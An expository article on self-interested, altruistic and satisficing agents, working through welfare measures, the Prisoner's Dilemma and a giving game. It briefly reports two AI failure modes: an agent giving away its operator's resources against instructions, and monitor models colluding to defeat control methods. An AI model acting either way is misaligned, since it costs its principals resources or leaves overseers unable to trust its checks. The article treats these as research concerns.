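# Self-interested, altruistic and satisficing agents in cooperative multi-agent systems

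## Agents, payoffs and the conflict between individual and group

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that share an environment and affect one another's results. An agent is a program or robot that chooses actions to pursue an objective. Examples of such systems are delivery robots in one building and trading programs on one exchange. The *Multiagent Systems* chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a university textbook, assumes that each agent acts autonomously on its own information, that the outcome depends on what all of them do, and that each has its own measure of how good an outcome is. A self-interested agent judges an outcome only by what it gets itself, an altruistic agent judges it by what everyone gets, and a satisficing agent first secures a minimum for itself and then helps others.

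Individual and group interests can conflict in an everyday setting such as a shared computing queue. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) describes two AI agents sharing a cluster with two graphics processors, the chips that run most machine-learning jobs. Each processor runs one job at a time, and unfinished jobs do not carry over when the reservation ends. The first agent has already submitted six jobs of about 18 minutes each, which occupy both processors until about a minute before the end. The second agent has six jobs of about 3 minutes each waiting behind them. The remaining minute is too short for any of these, so the second agent finishes nothing unless the first gives something up. On paper, cancelling one of the first agent's jobs would make room for all six of the second agent's, which take about 18 minutes in total.

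### Payoff, utility and welfare

An agent's payoff is what the agent itself gets from an outcome, leaving out any concern it has for others. In the queue, let the payoff be the number of jobs an agent completes. If the first agent keeps its place, it gets 6 and the other agent gets 0. If it cancels one job, it gets 5 and the other gets 6.

Utility is the quantity an agent acts to increase. The University of British Columbia's lecture *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory* (2006) defines a utility function as a mapping from states of the world to real numbers. When an agent does not know which state will result, it takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. This definition does not tie utility to the agent's own payoff, so two agents can both maximise correctly and still act differently. An agent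 whose utility is its own job count keeps all its slots in the queue, because 6 is more than 5, while one whose utility is the total job count cancels a slot, because 11 is more than 6.

The literature often uses "utility" for both quantities. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, mentions a very common assumption behind this habit, that an agent's utility depends only on the goods it receives. Under that assumption, payoff and utility are the same. "Self-interested" is also used broadly. In the British Columbia lecture, it means only that an agent has its own description of the states it likes and acts on that description, so an agent that likes others to do well would qualify. Comparing types of agent requires the narrower sense, in which a self-interested agent's utility is only its own payoff.

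Welfare is a measure of how well the whole group does. For agents 1 to *n* with payoffs *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, three measures are standard, and recent work such as *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (2026) still defines them in the same way:

- utilitarian welfare, the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ
- egalitarian welfare, the minimum, which is the payoff of the worst-off agent
- Nash welfare, the product *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

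They can disagree completely. Suppose two agents can reach one of three outcomes:

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 21 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

A has the highest sum, followed by B and then C. C has the highest minimum, followed by B and then A. B has the highest product, followed by C and then A.

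The sum does not depend on how payoffs are distributed. In Endriss's example, payoffs of 101 and 0 have a higher sum than 50 and 50. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) similarly points out that a population with half its members at 1 and half at 0 ranks equal to one in which everybody has 0.5. The product favours equality to some degree. Payoffs of 4 and 4 have the same sum as 2 and 6, but their product is 16 rather than 12. The weakness of both the product and the minimum is that they are extremely sensitive to one individual. A single payoff of 0 makes both measures 0, however well everyone else does.

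Adding payoffs makes sense only if a unit for one agent is worth as much as a unit for another. In the queue, the cancellation raises the sum from 6 to 11 if payoffs are counted in completed jobs. If they are counted in minutes of completed computing, the sum stays at 108, because the six 3-minute jobs take as long in total as the 18-minute job they replace. Whether giving way benefits the group, as measured by the sum, therefore depends on whether a short job matters as much as a long one.

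Endriss sets out which changes to the payoff scales leave each measure's ranking of outcomes unchanged. Adding a constant, say 5, to one agent's payoff in every outcome doesn't change the ranking by sum. Multiplying one agent's payoffs by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking by product, provided all payoffs are positive. The ranking by minimum depends only on who is better off than whom, not by how much. According to Endriss, the sum and Pareto efficiency (explained below) were the most widely used standards in the early multi-agent literature. "Welfare" without further qualification means the sum.

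### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the queue only one agent has anything to give. The Prisoner's Dilemma puts two agents in that position at once. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two suspects whom a prosecutor questions separately. Osborne (2002), in *Nash Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter, gives a version closer to the work of software agents. Two partners on a joint project can each work hard (cooperate) or slack off (defect). The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff, the second agent 2's:

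| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two self-interested agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. For both agents, defection strictly dominates cooperation, which means it yields more whatever the other agent does. Neither has to predict what the other will do, or even know the other's payoffs, to choose.

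A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. An outcome where only one agent defects is not an equilibrium either, because the other agent could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, since an agent that switched to cooperation alone would drop from 1 to 0.

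Yet both agents would be better off with 2 each than with 1 each. A change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off is a Pareto improvement, and an outcome that allows no such improvement is Pareto efficient. Mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient. Even payoffs of 3 and 0 are efficient, since any other outcome would leave the agent with 3 worse off. Endriss calls the criterion weak because giving everything to a single agent will usually satisfy it.

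All three welfare measures rank mutual cooperation first in this game, but they rank the other outcomes differently. The sum is 3 when one agent defects and 2 when both do, whereas the minimum and the product are both higher when both defect. These comparisons rely more on the payoff values than the argument about equilibrium does, since that argument needs only their order. Osborne states that the payoffs in the table have only ordinal significance, so adding them requires a further assumption about what they measure.

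This pattern is called a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Many failures to cooperate have a different structure. In the Stag Hunt, which Osborne also describes, two hunters get 2 each if both pursue a stag, a hunter who pursues a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and a hunter who pursues the stag alone gets 0. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium because neither hunter gains by leaving. Catching hares separately is also an equilibrium, so to cooperate, each hunter must be confident that the other will pursue the stag.

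In the queue, cancelling a job raises the total job count but is not a Pareto improvement, because the first agent ends up with 5 jobs when it could have had 6. Two self-interested agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma would both gain from an agreement if they could enforce it, whereas the first agent in the queue has nothing to gain unless the second can compensate it in some way.

### Common goals and open systems

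How often such conflicts arise depends on the agents' principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf they act. If one owner runs all the agents towards a single goal, their objectives need not conflict. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls the study of learning agents in this situation "team-based". All agents typically receive the same reward, and the difficulty is the technical one of working out whose action earned it. In a variant, each agent has its own reward and the common objective is the average of these rewards.

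In an open system, the agents serve different principals, and no single designer controls them. Each agent has its own reward, which makes learning easier in one respect, because the agent can see more directly how its actions affect that reward. But these settings, which Du and colleagues call mixed-motive, have many poor equilibria, which lead to social dilemmas. Dividing up resources also becomes harder because, according to the British Columbia lecture, participants who want different things can lie about what they want.

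Most real cases lie between full agreement and full conflict. The textbook's example is a pair of neighbouring shops that both want a clean street, compete for customers and are indifferent to much of what the other does. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses a catalogue of 144 games with two players and two actions each to show that, even among these simplest games, the great majority leave some room for joint gain.

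Researchers use "cooperative" in different senses for teams and open systems. In a team, the word describes the goal that the designer has set, so warehouse robots form a cooperative system even when they keep blocking each other's way. In an open system, it describes conduct, and an agent cooperates when it passes up a gain for itself so that the group can do better. The British Columbia lecture uses the word only in the first sense and calls everything else "competitive", while Du and colleagues treat the two as branches of one field.

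In an open system, an agent that gives way also gives up its principal's resources. If one laboratory owns both agents in the queue, it may want a long job cancelled in favour of six short ones. If the agents serve two customers, the one whose job is cancelled loses a result and may never have agreed to this. Cassel and colleagues raise this concern about their own experiment, noting that an agent that gives up its slots departs from its operator's instructions in order to serve an interest the operator never mentioned.

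### From benevolent agents to cooperative AI

The first researchers to study groups of artificial agents mostly worked on teams. Their field, distributed artificial intelligence, developed in the 1970s and 1980s around questions such as which data a set of processors should exchange, or how to stop agents from interfering with each other at a shared resource. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) observed that virtually everyone in the field assumed that agents' goals were identical or at least did not conflict. They named this the "benevolent agent assumption" and rejected it as a general basis for research. For example, an automated secretary arranging a meeting with another secretary has to represent its own employer's wishes. Even robots that share the ultimate goal of building a space station can have minor conflicts when fuel runs low.

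Rosenschein and Genesereth replaced benevolence with binding promises. Each agent chooses a move and also announces a set of joint outcomes that it would accept. If some outcome appears in every agent's set, it becomes a deal and all must carry out their part. Otherwise, each makes the move it chose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can safely offer the outcome that gives it 3, and it has no reason to offer the one that gives it 0. The other agent reasons likewise, so neither agent's favourite outcome will be in the other's set. Adding mutual cooperation to the offer therefore cannot lower an agent's payoff and may raise it from 1 to 2. Both agents add it, and it becomes the deal. Self-interested agents can thus reach the Pareto improvement without caring about each other. The proof requires that the agents know one another to be rational in this sense, and that something compels them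 to keep the deal.

Mohamed and Huhns, in *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, found two uses of the word "benevolent" in the literature. Some authors meant agents with shared or compatible goals, and others meant agents that grant every request for help. Edmund Durfee and colleagues objected in 1987 that agents of the first sort are really selfish, since they act only to further their own interpretation of the goals. The objection has some force, because an agent on a team may do everything its colleagues need and still give no weight to their payoffs as such.

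Researchers continued to study agents with partly conflicting interests through the 1990s, and in 1997 Sarit Kraus argued for studying them alongside pure teams. Cooperative AI took shape as a research field under that name around 2020, when Dafoe and colleagues wrote their agenda for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They defined it as AI research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They argued in part that machine learning had concentrated on the wrong games. Chess, Go and two-player poker are contests of pure conflict, so players gain nothing by cooperating. By a rough keyword count, work on such contests received about 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers, compared with 2 per cent in economics.

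The agenda separates "vertical" problems, in which a machine should do what one clear principal wants, from "horizontal" ones, in which several principals' preferences all count. Cooperative AI deals mainly with horizontal problems, through agents' ability to understand one another, communicate and make commitments, and through institutions such as norms and legal systems. Higher welfare within a group of agents can harm people outside it. Dafoe and colleagues warn that agents can use cooperative skill to exclude or coerce others. Cassel and colleagues add a case from AI safety, where some methods for controlling AI systems rely on one model to check another's work and fail if the two collude.

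Cooperative AI research, as the agenda defines it, takes agents' preferences as given and looks for better ways to act on them. An agent's designer must first decide whose payoffs the agent's utility should include and how much weight to give each.

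## The three types of agent defined and compared in one game

Two agents hold 10 units each of some resource, such as minutes of computing time. Each decides how many units to give to the other, without seeing the other's decision. A unit given away costs the giver 1 and is worth 2 to the receiver. If agent 1 gives *x*₁ units and agent 2 gives *x*₂, their payoffs are:

*p*₁ = 10 − *x*₁ + 2*x*₂

*p*₂ = 10 − *x*₂ + 2*x*₁

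The two payoffs add up to 20 + *x*₁ + *x*₂, so each unit given raises welfare by 1. It also lowers the giver's payoff by 1, which makes the game a social dilemma. If the agents could give only everything or nothing, they would get 20 each if both gave and 10 each if neither did. If only one gave, the giver would get 0 and the other 30. These payoffs are ten times those of the two project partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

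### Three decision rules

A self-interested agent chooses the gift that maximises its own payoff. Giving only lowers that payoff, so the agent gives nothing, whatever it expects from its partner. Two self-interested agents end with 10 each.

An altruistic agent maximises the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂. Each unit it gives adds 1 to the sum, so it gives all 10, and two altruistic agents end with 20 each. *Hydrodynamics of Cooperation and Self-Interest in a Two-Population Occupation Model* (2024), a physics paper that models agents choosing where to live in a city, also defines altruists as agents that maximise the total utility of the system instead of their own.

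A satisficing agent has a threshold *T*. It first maximizes min(*pᵢ*, *T*), the smaller of its own payoff and its threshold, so any payoff above the threshold counts the same as the threshold. Among the gifts that tie on this test, it picks the one that gives its partner the most. If its threshold is 4 and its partner gives nothing, it gives 6 units, because giving more would drop its payoff below 4.

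| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Gifts | Payoffs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | Self-interested | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 20 |
| Altruistic | Altruistic | 10, 10 | 20, 20 | 40 |
| Satisficing (*T* = 4) | Satisficing (*T* = 4) | 10, 10 | 20, 20 | 40 |
| Altruistic | Self-interested | 10, 0 | 0, 30 | 30 |
| Satisficing (*T* = 4) | Self-interested | 6, 0 | 4, 22 | 26 |

Two satisficing agents with this low threshold do as well as two altruists. Each knows that the other can spare at least 6 units, which become 12 for the receiver, so it can give away all 10 units and still have more than 4. With a self-interested partner, however, the altruist ends with 0 and its partner with 30, while the satisficing agent keeps 4 and its partner gets 22. Keeping those 4 units leaves the partner with 8 fewer and lowers the sum from 30 to 26.

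Kalenka and Jennings (1999), in *Socially Responsible Decision Making by Autonomous Agents*, used a simulated warehouse where agents unload lorries to make the general point that each decision rule affects the agent's own success and the system's success differently. None of the three rules is more rational than the others. In the panel discussion *Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Binmore, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 1998), Cristiano Castelfranchi argued that rationality is an "empty shell" for choosing well given some set of motives, and that economists tend to assume selfishness along with it. The altruist that ends at 0 has made no mistake by its own standard, since it ranks a sum of 30 above a sum of 20, but its principal bears the loss and has no units left.

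The altruist adds up payoffs because adding up utilities would count some agents' payoffs more than once. If an altruist with utility *p*₁ + *p*₂ faces a self-interested partner with utility *p*₂, their utilities sum to *p*₁ + 2*p*₂. If a unit were worth only 0.6 to the partner, giving it one would lower the sum of payoffs by 0.4 but raise the sum of utilities by 0.2. The altruist's payoff would count for less because it cares about its partner. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) gives a theorem that supports adding payoffs. If society defers to each individual on choices that affect only that individual, and individual preferences satisfy an independence condition, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of payoffs that leaves out concern for others.

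### Altruistic and selfless agents

A selfless agent maximises only its partner's payoff. In the giving game it gives all 10 units, just as an altruist does. If a unit is worth 0.5 to the receiver instead of 2, the altruist keeps its units, because each unit given would lower the sum of payoffs by 0.5. The selfless agent still gives everything, so two selfless agents end with 5 each, while two self-interested agents end with 10 each.

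Selfless and altruistic agents also differ in when they ask for help. In *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents*, Hogg and Jennings (2001) simulated "firebosses" who each protect one district of a park and can lend each other bulldozers. Their selfless agents lend a bulldozer whenever they can but never ask for one, even when there is a fire in their own district. An altruist would ask whenever it expected the extra bulldozer to save more land in its own district than the lender would lose.

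### Concern for others as a weight

Self-interest, altruism and selflessness are all special cases of one formula. An agent with self-weight *w*, a number from 0 to 1, maximises

*U*₁ = *w* *p*₁ + (1 − *w*) *p*₂

The agent is self-interested when *w* = 1 and selfless when *w* = 0. When *w* = ½, it ranks outcomes exactly as an altruist does. Hogg and Jennings build their agents on this formula, which they take from the economist John Harsanyi's work on social welfare.

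Giving one unit lowers *p*₁ by 1 and raises *p*₂ by 2, so the agent's utility changes by −*w* + 2(1 − *w*), or 2 − 3*w*. With a self-weight of 0.6, each unit given adds 0.2 to the agent's utility, while with 0.7 it subtracts 0.1. The change is the same for every unit, so the agent gives everything if *w* is below two thirds and nothing if *w* is above it. At exactly two thirds, it is indifferent between all gifts from 0 to 10.

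Varying the weight therefore gives a designer less control than the continuous scale suggests. Hogg and Jennings use five attitudes, with self-weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. In the giving game, agents with the first two weights give nothing and the rest give 10, so the five attitudes produce only two behaviours. In Hogg and Jennings's own simulation, the effects of a loan are uncertain and vary, so intermediate weights can make more difference.

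If a unit is worth *b* to the receiver, the agent switches between keeping and giving at a self-weight of *b*/(1 + *b*). Biologists know the same condition as Hamilton's rule, under which an animal helps a relative if the benefit, multiplied by their degree of relatedness, exceeds the cost. Here (1 − *w*)/*w* takes the place of relatedness, so a self-weight of two thirds corresponds to a relatedness of one half, the usual figure for full siblings. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) applies the rule to two moving agents that need to swap positions, which would normally end in deadlock. Even in this simple case, the cost and benefit are measured in different units, a difficulty noted in the paper. The giving game avoids this difficulty only by specifying what a unit is worth to each side.

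Other researchers put the weight on different scales. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) defines each agent's reward as its own payoff plus an altruism level λ times the average payoff of the others. A level of 0 means self-interest, and a negative level means that the agent gains from others' losses. In the giving game, an agent gives if λ is above ½. With two agents, λ = 1 makes an altruist. In a group of *n*, however, an agent weighs each other agent's payoff equally with its own only when λ = *n* − 1, because the formula averages the others' payoffs. In a group of eleven, an agent with λ = 1 gives each of the other ten only a tenth of the weight it gives itself. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model agents, uses a scale from −1 to 1 on which −1 means pure self-interest and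 0 means neutrality, so the same number can describe different agents in the two papers.

The all-or-nothing result comes from adding payoffs in fixed proportions. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) includes two alternatives that use the minimum instead. In the examples here, the agent starts with 10 units and its partner gives nothing. In the Rawlsian form, the agent maximises the lower of the two payoffs. If the partner also starts with 10, the agent gives nothing, because giving would leave it worse off than its partner. If the partner starts with only 1, the agent gives 3 units and both end at 7. The Leontief form weights each payoff before taking the minimum. If both start with 10, an agent that maximises the lower of 2*p*₁ and *p*₂ gives 2.5 units and ends at 7.5, with its partner at 15. Under either form, an agent can give part of what it has without having a threshold.

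### Altruistic motive and helpful behaviour

These rules describe what an agent pursues, which an observer cannot infer from its actions alone. A gift of 10 units could come from an altruist, a selfless agent, an agent with a self-weight of 0.6, a satisficing agent that expects a generous partner, or a self-interested agent that expects a reward. Castelfranchi distinguished two ways of getting agents to serve a group: outside incentives such as prizes and taxes, which work on selfish motives, and built-in motives such as sympathy or altruism. Agents driven by either may behave identically until someone removes the outside incentives.

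Some definitions leave out motive. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (2012), on communities whose members pay for favours in an internal currency, defines an altruist as anyone who always volunteers to fulfil a request, whether or not the other can pay. This definition is convenient for predicting what happens in the system, but it does not distinguish an altruist from a selfless agent. Cassel and colleagues are stricter, defining welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions affect others for those others' own sake. They call what they measure in language models "apparent" regard, because a model that shares its resources may be doing so as a means to some larger goal.

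Experimenters can narrow down the possibilities by changing the situation. *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (2023) first tests whether AI agents maximise their own payoff when nobody else is affected. Without that baseline, experimenters might mistake random choices for altruism. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that someone who observes agents in only one group generally cannot recover their underlying rewards, even when the observer knows how altruistic each agent is. Observing the same agents in several groups can remove the ambiguity, because a wrong guess about their rewards that fits one group's behaviour may not fit another's.

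Changing the value of a gift also helps tell agents apart in the giving game. At 2 per unit, agents with self-weights of 0.6 and 0.1 both give everything. At 1.2 per unit, the switching point falls to about 0.55, so the agent with 0.6 stops giving while the one with 0.1 continues. At 0.5 per unit, a selfless agent still gives after an altruist has stopped. These tests assume that knowing about the test does not change the agent's behavior.

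### Simon's plain satisficer

The word "satisficing" comes from a theory about choosing with limited knowledge and computing power, and originally had nothing to do with helping others. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected that economists credited people with calculations for which there was no evidence. To maximise, a chooser must know every option, put a value on each possible outcome and, where outcomes are uncertain, attach probabilities to them. Simon simplified this by letting payoffs take just two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with an aspiration level as the boundary. The chooser examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one.

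Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. The seller would do better with $25,000 than with $16,000, but Simon pointed out that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or reject each before seeing the next. If satisfactory offers come easily, the seller's aspiration level rises, and if none comes, it falls until some offer is good enough. Looking for a good enough option can also take far less search than looking for the best one. In two chess positions that Simon tried, a sequence of sixteen moves allowed about 10²⁴ variations, but searching for a merely good move meant examining fewer than 100.

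*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than 60 years of research, keeps the same two elements, an aspiration level and a search. It concludes that satisficing is typically inferior to maximising when the chooser knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities, but can do better when the best option is impossible to determine. In the giving game the chooser knows all of these, so the usual argument for satisficing does not apply.

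A plain satisficer with a threshold of 4 and a partner that gives nothing will settle for giving any amount from 0 to 6. If the first option it considers is keeping everything, it stops there and both agents end with 10. If it first considers giving 6, it ends with 4 and its partner with 22. Its partner's payoff therefore depends on the order of the search. The satisficing agent that helps also has a minimum, but it compares all the gifts that meet that minimum and chooses the one that helps its partner most. This requires more computation than Simon's satisficing, but it gives the agent a definite use for its surplus.

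Simon came close to a rule for groups. He allowed the payoff to be a list of numbers, which might be the payoffs of several people, and called an option satisfactory if every number reached its own minimum. A group using this rule would look for an outcome good enough for everyone, whereas a satisficing agent sets a minimum only for its own payoff.

A plain satisficing agent can even help others by accident. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) discusses agents that stop pursuing a reward once they have enough, partly because AI safety researchers worry about the side effects of agents that maximise without limit. In a shared environment, such an agent might leave others the resources it doesn't need. One utility the paper proposes, −|*T* − reward|, falls when the reward goes past the target *T*. With a target of 4 and a partner that gives nothing,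 this agent gets its highest utility by keeping exactly 4 units and giving 6 away, which matches the satisficing agent in the table. It would get the same utility from throwing the 6 units away, if the game allowed that.

### Concern for others above a threshold

Computer scientists call the satisficing agent's way of choosing thresholded lexicographic selection. "Lexicographic" means that the agent compares options as a dictionary orders words, looking at the second item only if the first is a tie. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, define it for any number of objectives in order of importance. Every objective except the last has a threshold. To compare two options, the agent

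1. replaces any value above its threshold with the threshold itself
2. compares the options on the most important objective, and chooses the higher if they differ
3. moves to the next objective if they tie, and so on down the list
4. compares the last objective without any cap.

For a satisficing agent, the first objective is its own payoff and the last is its partner's. Suppose its threshold is 4, its partner gives nothing, and it is considering gifts of 3, 6 and 8 units. These lead to payoffs of 7 and 16, 4 and 22, and 2 and 26. Capped at 4, its own payoffs are 4, 4 and 2, so a gift of 8 drops out. Gifts of 3 and 6 tie, and the agent turns to its partner's payoff, where 22 beats 16. It gives 6. (Its last objective could also be the sum of payoffs. The choice would be the same here, but an agent with that objective would keep its surplus if a gift destroyed value.)

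If no option reaches the threshold, the comparison ends at the first objective. With a threshold of 12 and a partner that gives nothing, a satisficing agent can get at most 10, by keeping everything. Giving 3 units yields 7. Both payoffs are below the cap, so they do not tie, and the agent keeps everything without considering its partner's payoff. Below its threshold, it therefore acts exactly like a self-interested agent. A plain satisficer might instead lower its aspiration level, and a satisficing agent could do the same. If its threshold fell from 12 to 8, it would start giving 2 units.

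No self-weight reliably produces the gift of 6. Against a partner that gives nothing, the possible outcomes lie on a straight line from (10, 10) to (0, 30), and all of them are Pareto efficient. An agent that maximises a weighted sum either chooses one end of the line or is indifferent among all the outcomes. Tercan and Prabhu give this as a general limitation of weighted sums, which can single out only some of the efficient outcomes. Thresholds have another advantage, since the agent needs no exchange rate between its objectives, which may be as different as money, time and carbon emissions. But a designer who uses thresholds loses the additive rewards that standard methods of training agents rely on.

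A hard threshold also means that an agent exactly at it will refuse to give up a hundredth of a unit, even if its partner would gain a thousand. Vamplew and colleagues mention a gentler alternative, in which the weight on an objective shrinks as the agent gets more of it. For instance, an agent could maximise 8 ln *p*₁ + *p*₂, where ln is the natural logarithm. If its partner gives nothing, it keeps 4 units, the same as with a threshold of 4. But if each unit given became worth 4 to the partner, it would keep only 2, whereas an agent with a hard threshold would still keep 4.

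Designers can also set the minimum relative to the best available result, which Tercan and Prabhu call slack. They contrast a threshold, "I need to get there in 30 minutes", with slack, such as accepting a journey at most 20 per cent slower than the fastest. A giving agent with 20 per cent slack gives 2 units if its partner gives nothing, because its best possible payoff is 10. If its partner gives 10 units, its best possible payoff is 30 and it gives 6. The agent always gives something, even when it is poor, so slack does not guarantee it a fixed minimum payoff.

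Maasai herders in East Africa follow a threshold rule in a relationship called *osotua*, or "umbilical cord". *Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer model of this rule. A herder asks for livestock only when its herd is below 64 animals, the minimum for a viable herd, and asks only for what it needs. Its partner gives as much of that as it can without its own herd falling below 64. Unlike the satisficing agent in the giving game, a herder gives only when asked. If two agents in that game followed the herders' rule with a threshold of 4 and 10 units each, neither would ask and both would stay at 10. Giving only on request misses gains when a unit is always worth twice as much to the other agent. It makes more sense when extra animals matter mainly to a herder who is short of them.

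### Raising the threshold

A threshold of 4 is well below the 10 units an agent can secure by itself. To see what a higher threshold does, suppose that each agent expects its partner to give *g* units. An agent that gives *x* units then expects a payoff of 10 − *x* + 2*g*, so it can give up to 10 + 2*g* − *T* units, within the limits of 0 and 10, and still reach its threshold *T*.

At a threshold of 12, this comes to 2*g* − 2. An agent that expects 10 units gives all of its own, and if both expect this, both end at 20. An agent that expects nothing cannot reach 12, so it gives nothing, and if both expect nothing, both end at 10. In both cases the expectations are correct, so neither agent has a reason to change. The payoffs are still those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the way the agents rank them makes the game resemble a Stag Hunt.

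The tipping point is a gift of 2. If each agent expects 2 units, each gives 2 and ends at 12, but this balance is unstable. Suppose the game repeats and each agent expects its partner to give what the partner gave last time. Gifts that start at 3 units grow to 4, then 6, then 10, while gifts that start at 1 unit fall to 0. Aktipis and colleagues describe a similar coordination problem among herders choosing between *osotua* and a system of debts. Partners can solve it if each knows the better rule and knows that the other knows it, which a shared norm makes easy.

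At a threshold of 22, an agent can give 2*g* − 12. If both agents begin by expecting 10 units, each will give only 8. Expecting 8, each gives 4. An agent expecting 4 would get only 18 even if it kept everything, so it gives nothing. Both agents end at 10, although each could have had 20, because together they want 44 units and the game can produce at most 40.

| Threshold of both agents | Where the pair settles |
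|---|---|
| Below 10 | 20 each, whatever they expect at first |
| From 10 to 20 | 20 each or 10 each, depending on what they expect |
| Above 20 | 10 each |

(In the middle range the fragile balance lies at a gift of *T* − 10.) A designer who raises the threshold to protect an agent should therefore check what the agent can get alone. If the threshold is below that amount, the agent gives first and does not need to trust anyone, but if it is above, each agent waits for the other to give.

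Relying on expectations is also risky. An agent that expects to receive 10 units and gives away all of its own ends with 0 if its partner gives nothing, even if its threshold was 4. It can be sure of keeping its minimum only if it counts only what it already holds, as the Maasai rule requires. If two such cautious agents have a threshold of 4, they give 6 units each, and each ends with 16 units instead of 20. With a threshold of 12, they would never give anything.

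### Information and exploitation

A self-interested agent needs to know only how its actions affect its own payoff, while an altruist must know how they affect everyone's payoffs, measured in comparable units. Hogg and Jennings judged this feasible with tens of agents but thought it would usually take too much computation with hundreds or thousands, and they had their agents estimate one another's utilities from past dealings. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (2025) argues that the choice of welfare measure should depend on which comparisons are meaningful, so an altruist that cannot compare payoffs may have no meaningful total to maximise. A satisficing agent with one partner does not need to compare payoffs, because it only has to know its own payoff and that a gift helps its partner. If there are several possible recipients, it must decide whose gain matters more,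 as an altruist does.

Others can exploit both kinds of helper by misrepresenting their needs. Aktipis and colleagues identify two ways to cheat under *osotua*: asking without being in need and refusing to give when able. Livestock is hard to hide, and among 183 Mukogodo Maasai herders, the number of animals in a herd had a correlation of 0.984 with the number its keeper owned. Aktipis and colleagues expect more cheating where partners can conceal what they have.

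Ken Binmore, an economist on the same panel as Castelfranchi, argued that a workable society "cannot rely on people being saints" and has to assume that people respond to incentives. This objection is less serious for a fleet with one owner, who can build every agent as an altruist and keep it that way. It is serious in an open system, where each principal chooses which agent to send. A self-interested agent earns its principal 30 against an altruist and 10 against another self-interested agent, while an altruist earns 20 and 0. The principals therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma of their own. A cautious satisficing agent with a threshold of 4 would earn 24 and 4, which reduces the disadvantage from 10 to 6 in each case.

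The table compares the types in the giving game. Exploitation is how much an agent loses, starting from 10, when its partner never gives.

| Type | Must know | Possible loss | Use of surplus | Response to scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | Its own payoffs | 0 | Keeps it | Keeps everything |
| Altruistic | Everyone's payoffs, in comparable units | 10 | Gives it wherever it adds most to the sum | Gives even its last unit if another gains more |
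| Satisficing, threshold *T* up to 10 | Its own payoff, its threshold and what helps others | 10 − *T* if it counts only what it holds, up to 10 if it relies on a gift | Gives away everything above *T* | Acts like a self-interested agent below *T* |
| Selfless | Others' payoffs | 10 | Gives it, even if the gift destroys value | Gives everything |
| Plain satisficer, threshold *T* up to 10 | Its own payoff from each option it examines | Anything from 0 to 10 − *T*, depending on the order of its search | Has no rule for it | Searches further or lowers its threshold |

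## Proofs about self-interested and altruistic agents

Self-interested agents defect in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, but they can sustain cooperation if they expect to meet again or can make binding deals. Altruistic agents would cooperate even in a single game, but can get stuck in poor outcomes that self-interested agents would leave. The proofs depend on assumptions about what the agents know, what they can enforce and whether their payoffs can be added up.

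### Repeated play

Take the payoffs of the two project partners: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector whose partner gets 0. After every round, the game continues with probability δ. Suppose both agents retaliate permanently, which means that they cooperate until one of them defects and then defect in every later round. An agent that keeps cooperating expects a total of

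2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

An agent that defects now gets 3 in this round and 1 in each later one:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ ½. Waiting to defect later doesn't help, because the agent would face the same comparison then. The threat is also credible, because once both agents defect in every round, neither gains by cooperating alone.

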